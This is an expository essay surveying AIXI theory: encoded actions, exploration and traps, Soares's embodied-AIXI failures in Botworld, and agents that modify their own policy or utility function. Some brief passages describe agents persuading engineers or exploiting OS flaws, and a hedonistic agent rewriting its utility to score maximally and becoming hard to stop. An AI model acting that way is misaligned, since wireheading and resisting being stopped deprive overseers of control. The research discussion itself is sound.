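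The construction also requires the environment to wait while the agent finishes a code. Suppose the engineer gives all three levers two-bit codes, but the agent can still output only 1,000 symbols. It can then pull green 500 times and collect 500, the same amount it could expect from pulling blue 1,000 times under the old arrangement, so the slower output cancels the whole advantage of the better lever. Adjusting the discount does not help, because the time really has passed. A robot that has to spell out a motor command bit by bit while falling over has the same problem.

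### Open-ended interfaces

Unlike a table of codes, an ordinary computer interprets typed text by general rules, and the people who connected the keyboard have no list of everything that text can do. An agent might type a program that exposes an unknown flaw in the operating system, or a letter that persuades an engineer to connect the green lever. A bug in a chess program's text interface may also let text have effects that nobody listed. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, observes that people plan at levels from small muscle movements up to the mental notion of doing something. Writing and running a program could likewise count as one action at a high level and as thousands of keystrokes at a low one.

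Such an interface can produce effects that its designers never thought of, and AIXI's hypotheses can describe them. These effects are compatible with the type argument because they are unknown effects of symbols already in the alphabet. The argument still applies to the keystrokes, but we can infer little from it about what the agent can do with them.

The effects an agent can have through an interface depend more on what its outputs cause than on the size of its alphabet. Let $E$ be an event, and let $P(E\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ be its probability when the agent outputs $a_1,\ldots,a_m$. If this probability differs between two output sequences, the agent can make $E$ more or less likely by choosing between them. If it is the same for every sequence, no code can help, because a coded message $x$ makes the buffer carry out some sequence $D(x)$, and $P(E\,\|\,D(x))$ has that same value. Examples of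 this second case are a lever behind glass that responds to nothing the agent outputs and heat from a processor that does the same amount of work whichever symbol it prints.

### From expressing an option to finding it

A 1,000-bit program is one of about $10^{301}$ strings of that length, and only a few of them may do anything useful. A practical agent would have no hope of finding those few without guidance. AIXI avoids this problem because its formula evaluates every string that fits within the horizon, but AIXI may still lack evidence about what the strings do.

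AIXI can get this evidence without trying strings one by one, because a short hypothesis such as "this terminal runs commands in a certain language" predicts the effects of strings that nobody has typed yet. A few successful commands, or a manual in front of the camera, can give that hypothesis most of the weight.

Generalising in this way depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that prevents it for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Each program begins with $m$ extra bits, and the universal computer flips the agent's $k$th action whenever the $k$th of these bits is 1. All patterns of flips are equally likely, so under the mixture the percepts do not depend on the actions, and every policy is optimal. An agent with this "indifference prior" has an alphabet that can spell out any action, but it considers every possible code equally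 likely and so has no reason to prefer one string to another.

With a more ordinary prior, AIXI explores when it expects the result to increase its reward. Genewein and colleagues note that, unlike agents that receive a bonus for novelty, AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. It has no separate "explore" action like the one in some theories of growing awareness. It explores by choosing an ordinary symbol partly for what it will reveal.

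A suspected trap can prevent this exploration, as with the green lever that might jam the machine. Suppose an agent at a terminal earns 0.6 per step from a familiar routine. It assigns probability 0.55 to an untried command raising its reward to 1 per step forever, and 0.45 to the command destroying the terminal and ending all reward. The expected reward from trying the command is 0.55 per step, so the agent stays with its routine. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts during the routine, so the agent's probabilities never change and it never types the command, even if the command is harmless.

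### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior extends this trap from one command to everything outside a chosen policy. They prove that for any computable policy $\pi$, universal mixture $\xi$ and number $\varepsilon>0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ for which $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal one after every history $h$ that $\pi$ could have produced, as long as the value of continuing with $\pi$, $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, is above $\varepsilon$. Values are scaled between 0 and 1.

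The proof builds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. From the first departure onwards, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

$\xi'$ includes $\xi$, so it still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights, which remain at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$.

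An agent that departs from $\pi$ gets nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise. The value of departing is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon$$

while following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$ by assumption. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99%, and it keeps to $\pi$ until it expects to earn no more than a hundredth of the maximum.

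The policy $\pi$ can perform badly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, an AIXI agent that is dogmatic about $\pi$ earns 1/3 per step on average, less than it would by tossing a coin. The two actions can already produce every possible sequence of predictions, including the perfect one.

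Excluding such priors as unnatural would require a definition of a natural universal computer. Leike and Hutter also call the computers behind these priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that a computer can imitate a reference computer with a short program does not exclude the dogmatic prior, because its computer needs only $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ extra bits to do this, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Also requiring a short translation in the other direction leaves open which reference computer to choose.

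The result has limits. An agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting bits, because the threat of later punishment cannot influence it. Leike and Hutter also mention an exception for environments in which the agent can always get back to every state. The value of the agent's behaviour then approaches the optimum if it looks further and further ahead as time passes. No command can do permanent damage in such an environment, so a patient agent can safely find out what each one does.

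### Optimal in the long run?

A natural standard for a learning agent is to eventually do as well as if it had known its environment from the start. Researchers use two versions of this standard. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the optimal value goes to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to 0, which allows occasional lapses.

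Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard for the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter trace the failure to discounting. Because a reward now counts for more than a reward later, the agent has to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible, when it still knows little and depends on its prior. It then doesn't explore enough to correct the prior's biases.

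### Adding exploration

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. Kim and Lee apply this to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own behaviour. Cole Wyeth had pointed out unjustified assumptions in an earlier proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. With random exploration, Kim and Lee can prove that the agent's value approaches the optimum to within a gap that depends on how often it explores.

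Random exploration works poorly with encoded actions. Suppose a designer gives about a million actions 20-bit codes, and the agent has a 0.1 probability of replacing each bit with a coin toss. The agent then chooses an action whose code differs from the preferred one in every bit with probability $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. If the agent instead drew a whole action at random with probability 0.1, it would draw each action with a probability of about $10^{-7}$. Catt's decoder avoids part of this problem. It turns random bits into actions in roughly the proportions that the action model predicts, so a chess program that explores at random would mostly try plausible moves.

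*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names Thompson sampling as a remedy. An agent using this method draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from $\xi$ instead of the punishing environment. After such a draw, the agent has no special reason to follow $\pi$, so it may deviate and discover that it isn't punished.

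Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents explore on purpose. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose results are hard to predict, and it wastes its time on noise: each toss of a coin that it knows to be fair is worth one bit to it, although it learns nothing. An information-seeking agent values a percept by how much it changes the weights of the hypotheses. If a history $h$ grows into $h'$, the gain is

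$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

The fair coin now has a value of 0. A command that reveals which of two equally likely hypotheses is true is worth one bit.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds this kind of curiosity to AIXI. At each decision it computes how much information it could gain. If the amount is above a threshold that slowly falls towards 0, the agent explores for a number of steps. Otherwise it maximises reward for one step and checks again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, a departure from $\pi$ that settled whether the punishing environment is real would yield about 0.08 bits of information on average. This amount does not shrink while the agent follows $\pi$, so the threshold must eventually fall below it, and the agent must then try something else.

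BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever universal computer defines its prior. The result requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than its age. Discounting by a constant factor satisfies this condition. Encoding each action in $d$ bits only makes the horizon $d$ times longer, so the condition still holds.

The strong standard requires some randomness, because no deterministic policy can meet it in every computable environment. Catt describes an agent called Inq that meets it, as long as the agent does not become more and more far-sighted. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length, called "expeditions", and is more likely to start one that it expects to yield more information. It follows long expeditions less often than short ones. It can still explore infinitely often as its chance of exploring goes to 0, for example if that chance is $1/t$ at step $t$.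 An agent with encoded actions needs plans of several steps, because a single bit of an unfinished code reveals nothing.

### The risks of trying everything

An agent that is sure to find the best string in every environment must also try the bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. For an agent at a terminal, these would include the command that erases its own disk. Catt's thesis contains a related theorem that every asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated.

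The standard itself is also questionable. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet the weak version by walking into a trap, because once it is stuck, the best possible value may be close to 0 and easy to achieve. They add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Some proposals therefore leave exploration to someone else. Catt's agent Mentee explores by following a human mentor's policy, and it asks for help less often as it learns. It is not asymptotically optimal, but it eventually does better than its mentor. In simulated grid worlds with traps, it also did better than asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps.

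Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent combines mentors with deliberate pessimism. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose $L=99$ and the agent expects 0.9 per step from its routine. A new command might bring 1 per step forever, or with probability $p$ it might bring $-99$ per step forever. The command has an expected reward of $1-100p$ per step, so the agent types it only if $p$ is below 1 in 1,000.

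A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to $-1$ or lower. Mentors also take over at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to match or outdo its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove a safety result for any event that a short program can recognise in the history. The agent's own optimising policy never causes such an event before a mentor has caused it.

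This pessimism resembles the dogmatic prior, since in both cases the possibility of a permanent loss keeps the agent to familiar behaviour. Leike and Hutter treat the effect as a malfunction, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen use it as a safeguard and rely on the mentors to do the exploring. Their safety result applies to useful discoveries as well as harmful ones. If a simple command would open up a valuable option but no mentor ever types it, the optimising policy won't type it either, even though the alphabet contains every key it needs.

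## What does a physically built AIXI fail to do because it controls only its output?

Encodings and exploration improve what an agent can do through its output, but a physical computer also affects its surroundings in other ways, such as through its heat or its stored program. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014), Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that these effects would make a physically built AIXI fail at tasks an intelligent agent should manage.

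### AIXItl

Since AIXI is uncomputable, Soares mostly discusses AIXItl, Hutter's computable version. Before its first action, AIXItl searches through proofs to find programs of at most $l$ bits that choose actions and provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. At each step, it runs every such program for at most $t$ units of time and outputs the action of the program with the highest estimate.

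AIXItl runs about $2^l$ programs at each step, so one step takes roughly $t\cdot2^l$ units of time. For $l=1{,}000$ this is more than $10^{300}$. AIXItl is computable but far too slow to build, so arguments about a "built" AIXItl are thought experiments.

Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits. A reader of Soares's post points out that this claim covers only programs whose performance AIXItl can prove. Soares raises a different problem, which is that a physical AIXItl chooses only the symbols it produces. The program in its memory is a second output whenever something in the world responds to it, and AIXItl doesn't choose that program.

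### Botworld

Soares and Benja Fallenstein built a simulated world called Botworld to study such cases. MIRI's *New Report* describes it as a cellular automaton, a grid that changes in discrete steps according to fixed rules. The grid contains robots that can move, carry items and inspect each other. Each robot has a register machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of numbered registers. At every step the world carries out the robots' latest commands and then runs their register machines to get their next commands.

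A robot in Botworld acts by leaving a command in its output register. In AIXI's interaction loop, this command would be the robot's only effect on the world. In Botworld, the robot's other registers are also part of the world, so one robot can inspect another, read its program and react to it. Soares's *Exploring Botworld* explains that he and Fallenstein use the system to reduce awkward situations to minimal examples, such as an agent whose code others can read or one that runs on several machines.

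### The Precommitment game

The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot, Rob, starts in the left cell with cargo worth 1 dollar. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth 100 dollars. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end, or zero if Rob is not there. Shields protect Omega for the whole game, so Rob cannot take Omega's cargo by force.

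Omega is willing to trade. It will drop its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will do the same. It cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl to find out, so it inspects the first eight of Rob's registers, R0 to R7. R0, R1 and R2 are the program, input and output registers. The other five must contain the following:

- R3 is empty.
- R4 contains the command to drop the cargo.
- R5 contains a wait loop that starts R6 when it ends.
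- R6 copies the command from R4 into the output register and then starts R7.
- R7 contains another wait loop, after which Rob may run any program.

A wait loop repeats until the world empties the output register, which happens once per step. Anyone who reads these registers can therefore see that Rob will drop its cargo on the next step and do nothing else. Omega may turn away robots that would have kept their side of the deal, but it never trusts one that would not. To win, Rob has to do the following:

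| Step | Rob's command | What Rob's registers must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move right | Any program that gives this command |
| 2 | None | The arrangement above, while Omega inspects it |
| 3 | Drop the cargo worth 1 dollar | The program from R6, which gives this command |
| 4 | Lift the cargo worth 100 dollars | Any program that gives this command |
| 5 | Move left | Any program that gives this command |

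AIXItl can output the right command at every step, but it fails at step 2 because the registers that Omega inspects contain AIXItl's own program instead of the required one. Omega keeps its cargo, and at step 4 Rob finds nothing worth 100 dollars to lift. At best, AIXItl finishes at home with its original cargo.

Let $R(c,s)$ be Rob's score if it issues the commands $c$ and its registers contain $s$ during the inspection. AIXItl chooses $c$, but $s$ stays fixed at $s_0$, its own program. The two limits are

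$$\max_c R(c,s_0)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{c,s}R(c,s)=100$$

Training does not change this. Soares lets the game repeat as often as necessary for AIXItl to learn the rules, and Rob can also read Omega's program. Even if AIXItl learned to predict with near certainty that Omega trades with any robot whose registers pass the test, its score would still be 1, just as full knowledge of the green lever did not help an agent that could pull only red and blue. Larger values of $t$ and $l$ let AIXItl consider more programs before it picks a command, but they don't let it choose anything other than a command. Soares adds that AIXI itself would fail in a version of Botworld whose robots could run it.

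A short program supplied with the game does win. Soares calls its strategy hard-coded and hardly rational, but he thinks a generally intelligent agent should be able to learn the same behaviour. Alex Mennen objected in a comment that the program wins because its author knew the rules. He argued that AIXI and other learning agents without that knowledge would probably rewrite themselves into something useless before they learned to do better. The game therefore proves that AIXItl cannot use an option its hardware has, but not that some other general learner would find that option.

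### The HeatingUp game

Few real partners would demand a particular arrangement of registers, so Soares gives a second example in which nobody reads any code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with Rob's first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob has to do a lot of computation to work out how to exploit Omega, and this heats its processor. Omega measures the temperature, defects if it rises, and cooperates otherwise. A robot that knows this should cooperate without thinking hard, which earns 2.

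AIXItl runs its huge collection of programs at every step, even when it ends up cooperating, so Rob is always hot, Omega always defects, and Rob earns 1. The alphabet has symbols for cooperating and exploiting but none for computing less. Encoding extra actions as sequences of symbols would not help either, because no sequence changes the temperature.

One reader suggested that Rob could make the temperature uninformative by running hot in every round and cooperating most of the time. If Rob exploits Omega in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, Omega earns $2(1-q)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better by cooperating if $q<1/2$. Rob would earn $2+q$, more than by staying cool. Soares replied that variations of the game may allow such strategies, but his version specifies an Omega that openly follows its rule. AIXItl's low score therefore depends on a partner that does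 not adapt.

### The box with ten prizes

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) replaces Omega with a box of prizes. An agent can take one prize with the action P, or crack the box open and take all ten with the action X. Cracking it requires reversing a hash, a calculation designed to be very hard to undo. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is 1 for P, 10 for X, and 0 for either action if the agent has overheated.

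Soares argues that Hutter's framework cannot express this game. Suppose two agents both output X, but one stays cool by using an efficient method and the other heats up by using brute force. The box gives 10 to the cool agent and 0 to the hot one. An environment in Hutter's sense receives the same symbol from both, so it must give them the same chances of each reward. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is meant to compare agents, and no such environment can represent the box for that purpose.

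The argument is weaker for a single agent. If one machine always overheats when it outputs X, an ordinary environment can represent this as "X gives reward 0". That agent could learn which of its actions are rewarded, but none of its hypotheses would give the same action more reward after a shorter calculation.

### Wyeth's objection

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they correlate with events in its environment, including heat. If it does not control them, the test is somewhat unfair, although the agent could still learn from experience to predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on which part of the machine one counts as the AIXI approximation.

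For example, an engineer could add an "idle" symbol to Rob's alphabet that slows the processor for the next round. Rob would then learn in the ordinary way that it earns 2 after idling and 1 otherwise. But deciding whether to idle also produces heat, so that calculation would have to be small. A reader of Soares's post similarly imagined an AIXI approximation that selects the thoughts of a simpler agent below it. Wyeth tried to develop a model in which AIXI sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but concluded that AIXI has too much computing power for the model to be very informative.

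Wyeth and Soares disagree more about whom to blame than about what would happen. The agent can learn to stay cool if its action alphabet includes "idle". Otherwise, it can at most predict its losses. Adding a thermometer would improve its predictions but would not give it a way to cool down.

### Side channels as means of action

An agent can deliberately use side channels such as heat and readable code only if its outputs affect them. Soares mentions a case in which outputs did affect a side channel. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search could choose how to connect the components, and some connections happened to make a radio, although nobody had listed building one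 as an option.

People can also influence their own thinking through ordinary movements. One reader defended AIXI by noting that humans cannot stop their brains from emitting heat at will. Another replied that a person could sit in ice water or take a sedative, and that others could verify this. A robot with an arm might likewise switch on a fan or unplug some of its processors. AIXItl could learn to use the fan because the motor commands for doing so are in its alphabet and have visible results. Unplugging processors is harder for it to evaluate because doing so changes how well it will choose later actions.

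### Objections about the wiring

Soares agrees that an AIXI outside Botworld could write the program that Rob runs, and that this program could win the Precommitment game. But the outside agent has a different action set, since it chooses programs for Rob instead of Rob's commands. Soares also considers using AIXI only for comparison, by measuring a real agent against a hypothetical AIXI outside the world. But Legg and Hutter's measure assumes that every agent it scores is separate from its environment, and it is unclear how to extend the measure to agents that are not.

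Another critic divides any robot that runs AIXItl into a part that does AIXItl's calculations and a "router" that turns the results into physical actions. The critic argues that a router that cannot carry out "move right" would make any program fail, however intelligent. On this view, the Precommitment game is evidence of a badly designed router, not of a flaw in AIXItl. The critic would have preferred an example that tests what AIXItl is clever enough to choose rather than what it can physically do.

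This is a fair description of the game, but it does not solve the problem of the action alphabet, because someone still has to design the router.

The obvious fix is to connect the output to the program registers, so that Rob can rewrite itself. Soares objects that Rob would then be AIXItl only until its first rewrite. Proofs about AIXItl, such as those showing that its predictions improve with experience, assume that the same program keeps running. An agent that has replaced its program might no longer have a model of its environment at all. Some variant might be trainable to act like AIXItl most of the time and still win the game, but Soares did not know how to build one. He preferred to study models designed from the start for self-modification.

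One reader proposed a way to keep AIXItl intact:

1. AIXItl receives the state of the robot's machine as an observation and outputs a new program.
2. The robot stores a backup of its current state where the new program cannot reach it.
3. The robot runs the new program, which must be in a language whose programs always halt.
4. The robot reloads the backup, and AIXItl takes its next step.

AIXItl does not notice how much time passes while the new program runs. The arrangement might win the Precommitment game, because Omega examines only eight registers and allows any program to follow R7, so the backup could be in a ninth register and R7 could lead to the instructions that reload it. The reader acknowledged that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, that other parts of the world might damage the backup, and that a stricter Omega could refuse to trade with a robot that has a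 backup.

This proposal gives AIXItl a much larger action set by replacing commands such as "lift" with entire programs for the robot. AIXItl can choose among these programs without losing its guarantees because it never really replaces itself. But a designer had to notice that the registers mattered and connect them, so AIXItl did not discover these actions itself.

### Hypotheses about a successor

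AIXI's hypotheses include detailed simulations of the world, which could contain the robot's camera, its motors and even the waste heat of its processor. But such a simulation would take the voltage on the robot's output wire from the action that AIXI supplies. Nothing that happens to the simulated processor affects AIXI's choices, so the voltage would still follow them if a laser cut that processor in half. These simulations therefore don't support some readers' idea that AIXI might learn about self-modification without any rewiring.

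A more elaborate hypothesis avoids this. AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds in which its actions have effects until a certain moment and none afterwards. From then on, another part of the world, the "successor", controls whatever AIXI's output used to control. AIXI can influence the successor only before the switch, for instance by moving a robot arm that writes the successor's program. In such a world, planning for the successor amounts to planning a self-modification.

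The readers who doubted this argument accepted that the class contains these hypotheses but not that AIXI would find them likely. Every successor in the class is computable, so none can be AIXI itself. Each hypothesis must also specify the successor's program and when the switch happens, which makes it longer and lowers its prior weight. AIXItl has a further problem because it considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps per turn but, as Soares points out, must itself run for longer than that. It therefore gives probability zero to any world that contains it.

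Experience can't raise these weights in time either. Suppose a successor hypothesis takes 20 more bits to specify than the same world without a switch. Until something rewrites the robot's program, the two hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the odds between them stay at $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Watching engineers reprogram other robots would not show which is right, because both hypotheses can describe those robots correctly and differ only about the one AIXI controls. AIXI needs the right hypothesis before the first rewrite, but the evidence that would distinguish the two comes only after it.

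A defender of the successor hypotheses agreed that careless experiments could be fatal and suggested built-in self-preservation instincts or a guardian to protect the agent while it learns. One of the doubters replied that permanent mistakes are a problem for every agent, not just AIXI. If a guardian let the agent survive some small rewrites, the agent might learn from them, but nobody in the discussion showed that it would.

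### Overheating that changes the agent's decisions

Wyeth proposes a different HeatingUp game, in which heat makes the hardware malfunction so that the agent takes actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict these malfunctions, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them. Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler version, in which a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear accident and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

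Suppose the robot can earn 0.6 by working in the corridor. In the contaminated room it earns 1 if it cleans and 0 if it spills waste, and the radiation turns half of its attempts to clean into spills. Going in is therefore worth only 0.5. AIXI calculates the value of going in as

$$\max(1,0)=1$$

because its formula assumes that it will carry out the better of the two actions. If its history records what the robot really did, experience won't correct this. The robot sees a reward of 1 after every cleaning and 0 after every spill, just as it predicted, and it has no hypothesis about why it spilled anything.

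This example shows a failure of judgement, as the critic requested, rather than a physical limitation. Staying in the corridor is the better option and is in AIXI's action alphabet, but AIXI rejects it because it misjudges the alternative. Adding more actions would not solve the problem. This is a case of action corruption, and the proposed remedies change how the agent treats its own actions.

### Upgrades

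Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Soares's, made a related argument that AIXI would see little use in improving the computer it runs on. AIXI has no hypotheses about how its reasoning depends on its hardware, which Bensinger calls "bridge hypotheses". It might learn everything about a computer in the room, including that the computer's camera supplies its observations, and still not treat that computer as what does its thinking.

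Suppose a robot running an AIXI approximation earns a reward of 10 with its present processor. A faster one would help it find better plans and earn 15, but installing it would reduce its reward by 1. An engineer would install it, since 14 is more than 10. The robot, however, assumes that it will find the best plan with either processor. If it calculates that this plan is worth $V$, it values installing the faster processor at $V-1$, so it never does.

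This holds even if someone else installs the processor and the robot's rewards go up. The rewards go up because the robot chooses better actions, but its hypotheses predict rewards from actions and may already have predicted high rewards for these actions. If so, the robot has no reason to attribute the increase to the processor.

Soares makes the same point about damage in the discussion below his post. AIXItl would not pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its prediction code, because it assumes it will keep acting like AIXItl. It might learn to protect its memory if damage always happened to lower its rewards, but he does not expect this to hold in every situation.

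The assumption about its future choices does little harm to AIXI itself, which has unlimited computing power and needs no upgrade. Soares calls it a fine assumption for such an agent. He is concerned about real systems that might acquire new hardware and redesign themselves, which researchers cannot use AIXI to study. One reader questioned whether this is a failure at all, and compared the complaint to faulting a nuclear reactor with a built-in brake on its reaction for not being a bomb.

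## What happens when rewriting oneself is put on the list of actions?

In Soares's games, AIXItl chooses a robot's commands but not the program in the robot's memory. The most direct fix is to make the program part of the action, so that at each step the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy to use at the next step. A series of papers beginning in 2011 works out how such an agent would behave.

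### Actions as pairs

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, study an agent closely modelled on AIXI that can modify its own code. The environment can read the code but not change it, so the agent's rewards can depend on its code. In their "Simpleton Gambit", the agent is offered a very high reward for turning itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, an agent that maximises utility accepts a genuine offer but does very badly if the offer is false. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step, the offer is 1 per step forever, and a simpleton without the bonus earns 0. The agent cannot reverse the change, and it accepts if it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not.

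In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) defines a "self-modifying policy function", which maps each history to a pair consisting of an action and the policy function the agent will use next. He assumes that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy functions only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, he proves that an agent that always picks the best pair never switches. If switching were better, the new function would have to do better than the old one after some later observation, but the old one already picks the best pair after every history.

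*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) adds limits on computing time and memory. The agent's policy receives only the latest observation, so the agent has to use self-modification as its memory, writing anything worth remembering into the code of its successor.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the most detailed version. It has a finite set $\check{\mathcal{A}}$ of world actions, a set $\mathcal{P}$ of names, and a map $\iota$ that assigns a policy to each name. The action alphabet is the set of pairs

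$$\mathcal{A}=\check{\mathcal{A}}\times\mathcal{P},\qquad a_t=(\check a_t,\,p_{t+1}),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\iota(p_{t+1})$$

The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ chooses the next pair. Computer programs are an obvious choice for the names, with an interpreter as $\iota$. The agent keeps its current policy by choosing that policy's name again. If there is only one name, the model reduces to an ordinary agent.

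Learning does not count as self-modification here. AIXI acts differently as its history grows, but it always follows the same policy, which maps histories to actions. Everitt and colleagues say the same of standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning.

### Realistic and ignorant predictions

An agent that can replace its policy can predict its later actions in two ways. A realistic prediction takes the action at step $t$ from $\pi_t$, the policy that the agent chose one step earlier. An ignorant prediction takes it from the original policy $\pi_1$, whatever names the agent has chosen since:

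$$\rho_{\text{re}}(a_t\mid h)=\pi_t(a_t\mid h),\qquad \rho_{\text{ig}}(a_t\mid h)=\pi_1(a_t\mid h)$$

The predictions of percepts are the same in both cases.

Take the machine whose red lever pays 0.4 on average and whose blue lever pays 0.5. Let there be two names: B always pulls blue and chooses B again, and R always pulls red and chooses R again. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling blue forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and pulling red forever is worth 4. If the agent's present policy is B, its four possible actions have these values:

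| Action | Realistic value | Ignorant value |
|---|---|---|
| (blue, B) | 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 | 5 |
| (blue, R) | 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 | 5 |
| (red, B) | 0.4 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.9 | 4.9 |
| (red, R) | 0.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 4 | 4.9 |

The ignorant values are the same for both names because the calculation assumes that B will stay in charge. An agent that uses them may pick (blue, R) expecting 5 but get 4.1. AIXI's formula makes the same assumption about the agent's later choices, which is why the cleaning robot goes back into the contaminated room. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the dualistic picture are typically ignorant in this sense.

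### Policies without names

Even this enlarged alphabet cannot include every possible self-modification. Suppose there are two world actions, one percept and $n$ names, which makes $2n$ actions. At the second step there are $2n$ possible histories, one for each first action, and a policy can respond to each with any of the $2n$ actions. Counting only these second-step choices, there are $(2n)^{2n}$ different policies. With one name there are already four. If the designer names all four, there are eight actions and $8^8$ = 16,777,216 policies. Each new name adds actions, and the new actions create far more policies than there are names.

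Infinitely many names do not help. If every policy in the set $\Pi$ of all policies had its own name, there would be at least as many actions and histories as policies. Since a policy is a function from histories to actions, this would imply

$$|\Pi|\;\ge\;2^{|\Pi|}\;>\;|\Pi|$$

which is a contradiction. The second inequality is Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than members. One can also describe a policy that has no name. If the first action was (blue, $p$), it takes any action other than the one that the policy named $p$ would take at that point. It therefore differs from every named policy after at least one history.

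If policies are named by programs, uncomputable policies have no names. This doesn't matter for a robot, which could not run them anyway. But AIXI's own policy is uncomputable, so an AIXI-like agent might have no name for the policy it already follows, and so no way to choose to keep it. Everitt and colleagues solve this by adding a name $p^*$. They take a policy that is optimal when only world actions are available, and let $p^*$ name the policy that takes the same world actions and always chooses $p^*$ again. They prove that this policy is still optimal after the new name is added to the action set.

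The other missing policies don't matter for the agent's reward. Any policy together with its successors produces the same world actions as some fixed policy, and has the same value. The proof assumes modification-independence, meaning that percepts and utilities depend only on the agent's world actions, not on which names it has chosen.

### When would an agent choose to change?

Everitt and colleagues also let agents change their utility function, the rule that scores histories. At each step such an agent picks a world action and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that its successor will maximise. They compare three ways of valuing an action $a_t$ after a history $h$:

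$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a_t)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V$ is the value of the history after the next percept, computed in the same way. The superscript on $V$ shows which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. The hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two agents use their current one.

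A hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, this gives it the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever it does in the world. At the lever machine, it would value the change at 10 and pulling blue forever at 5. After the change, it has no reason to prefer blue to red. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving high scores and may be hard to stop.

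An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because the name it picks doesn't affect the value it calculates, as in the lever example. It may therefore replace its policy with a bad one by accident.

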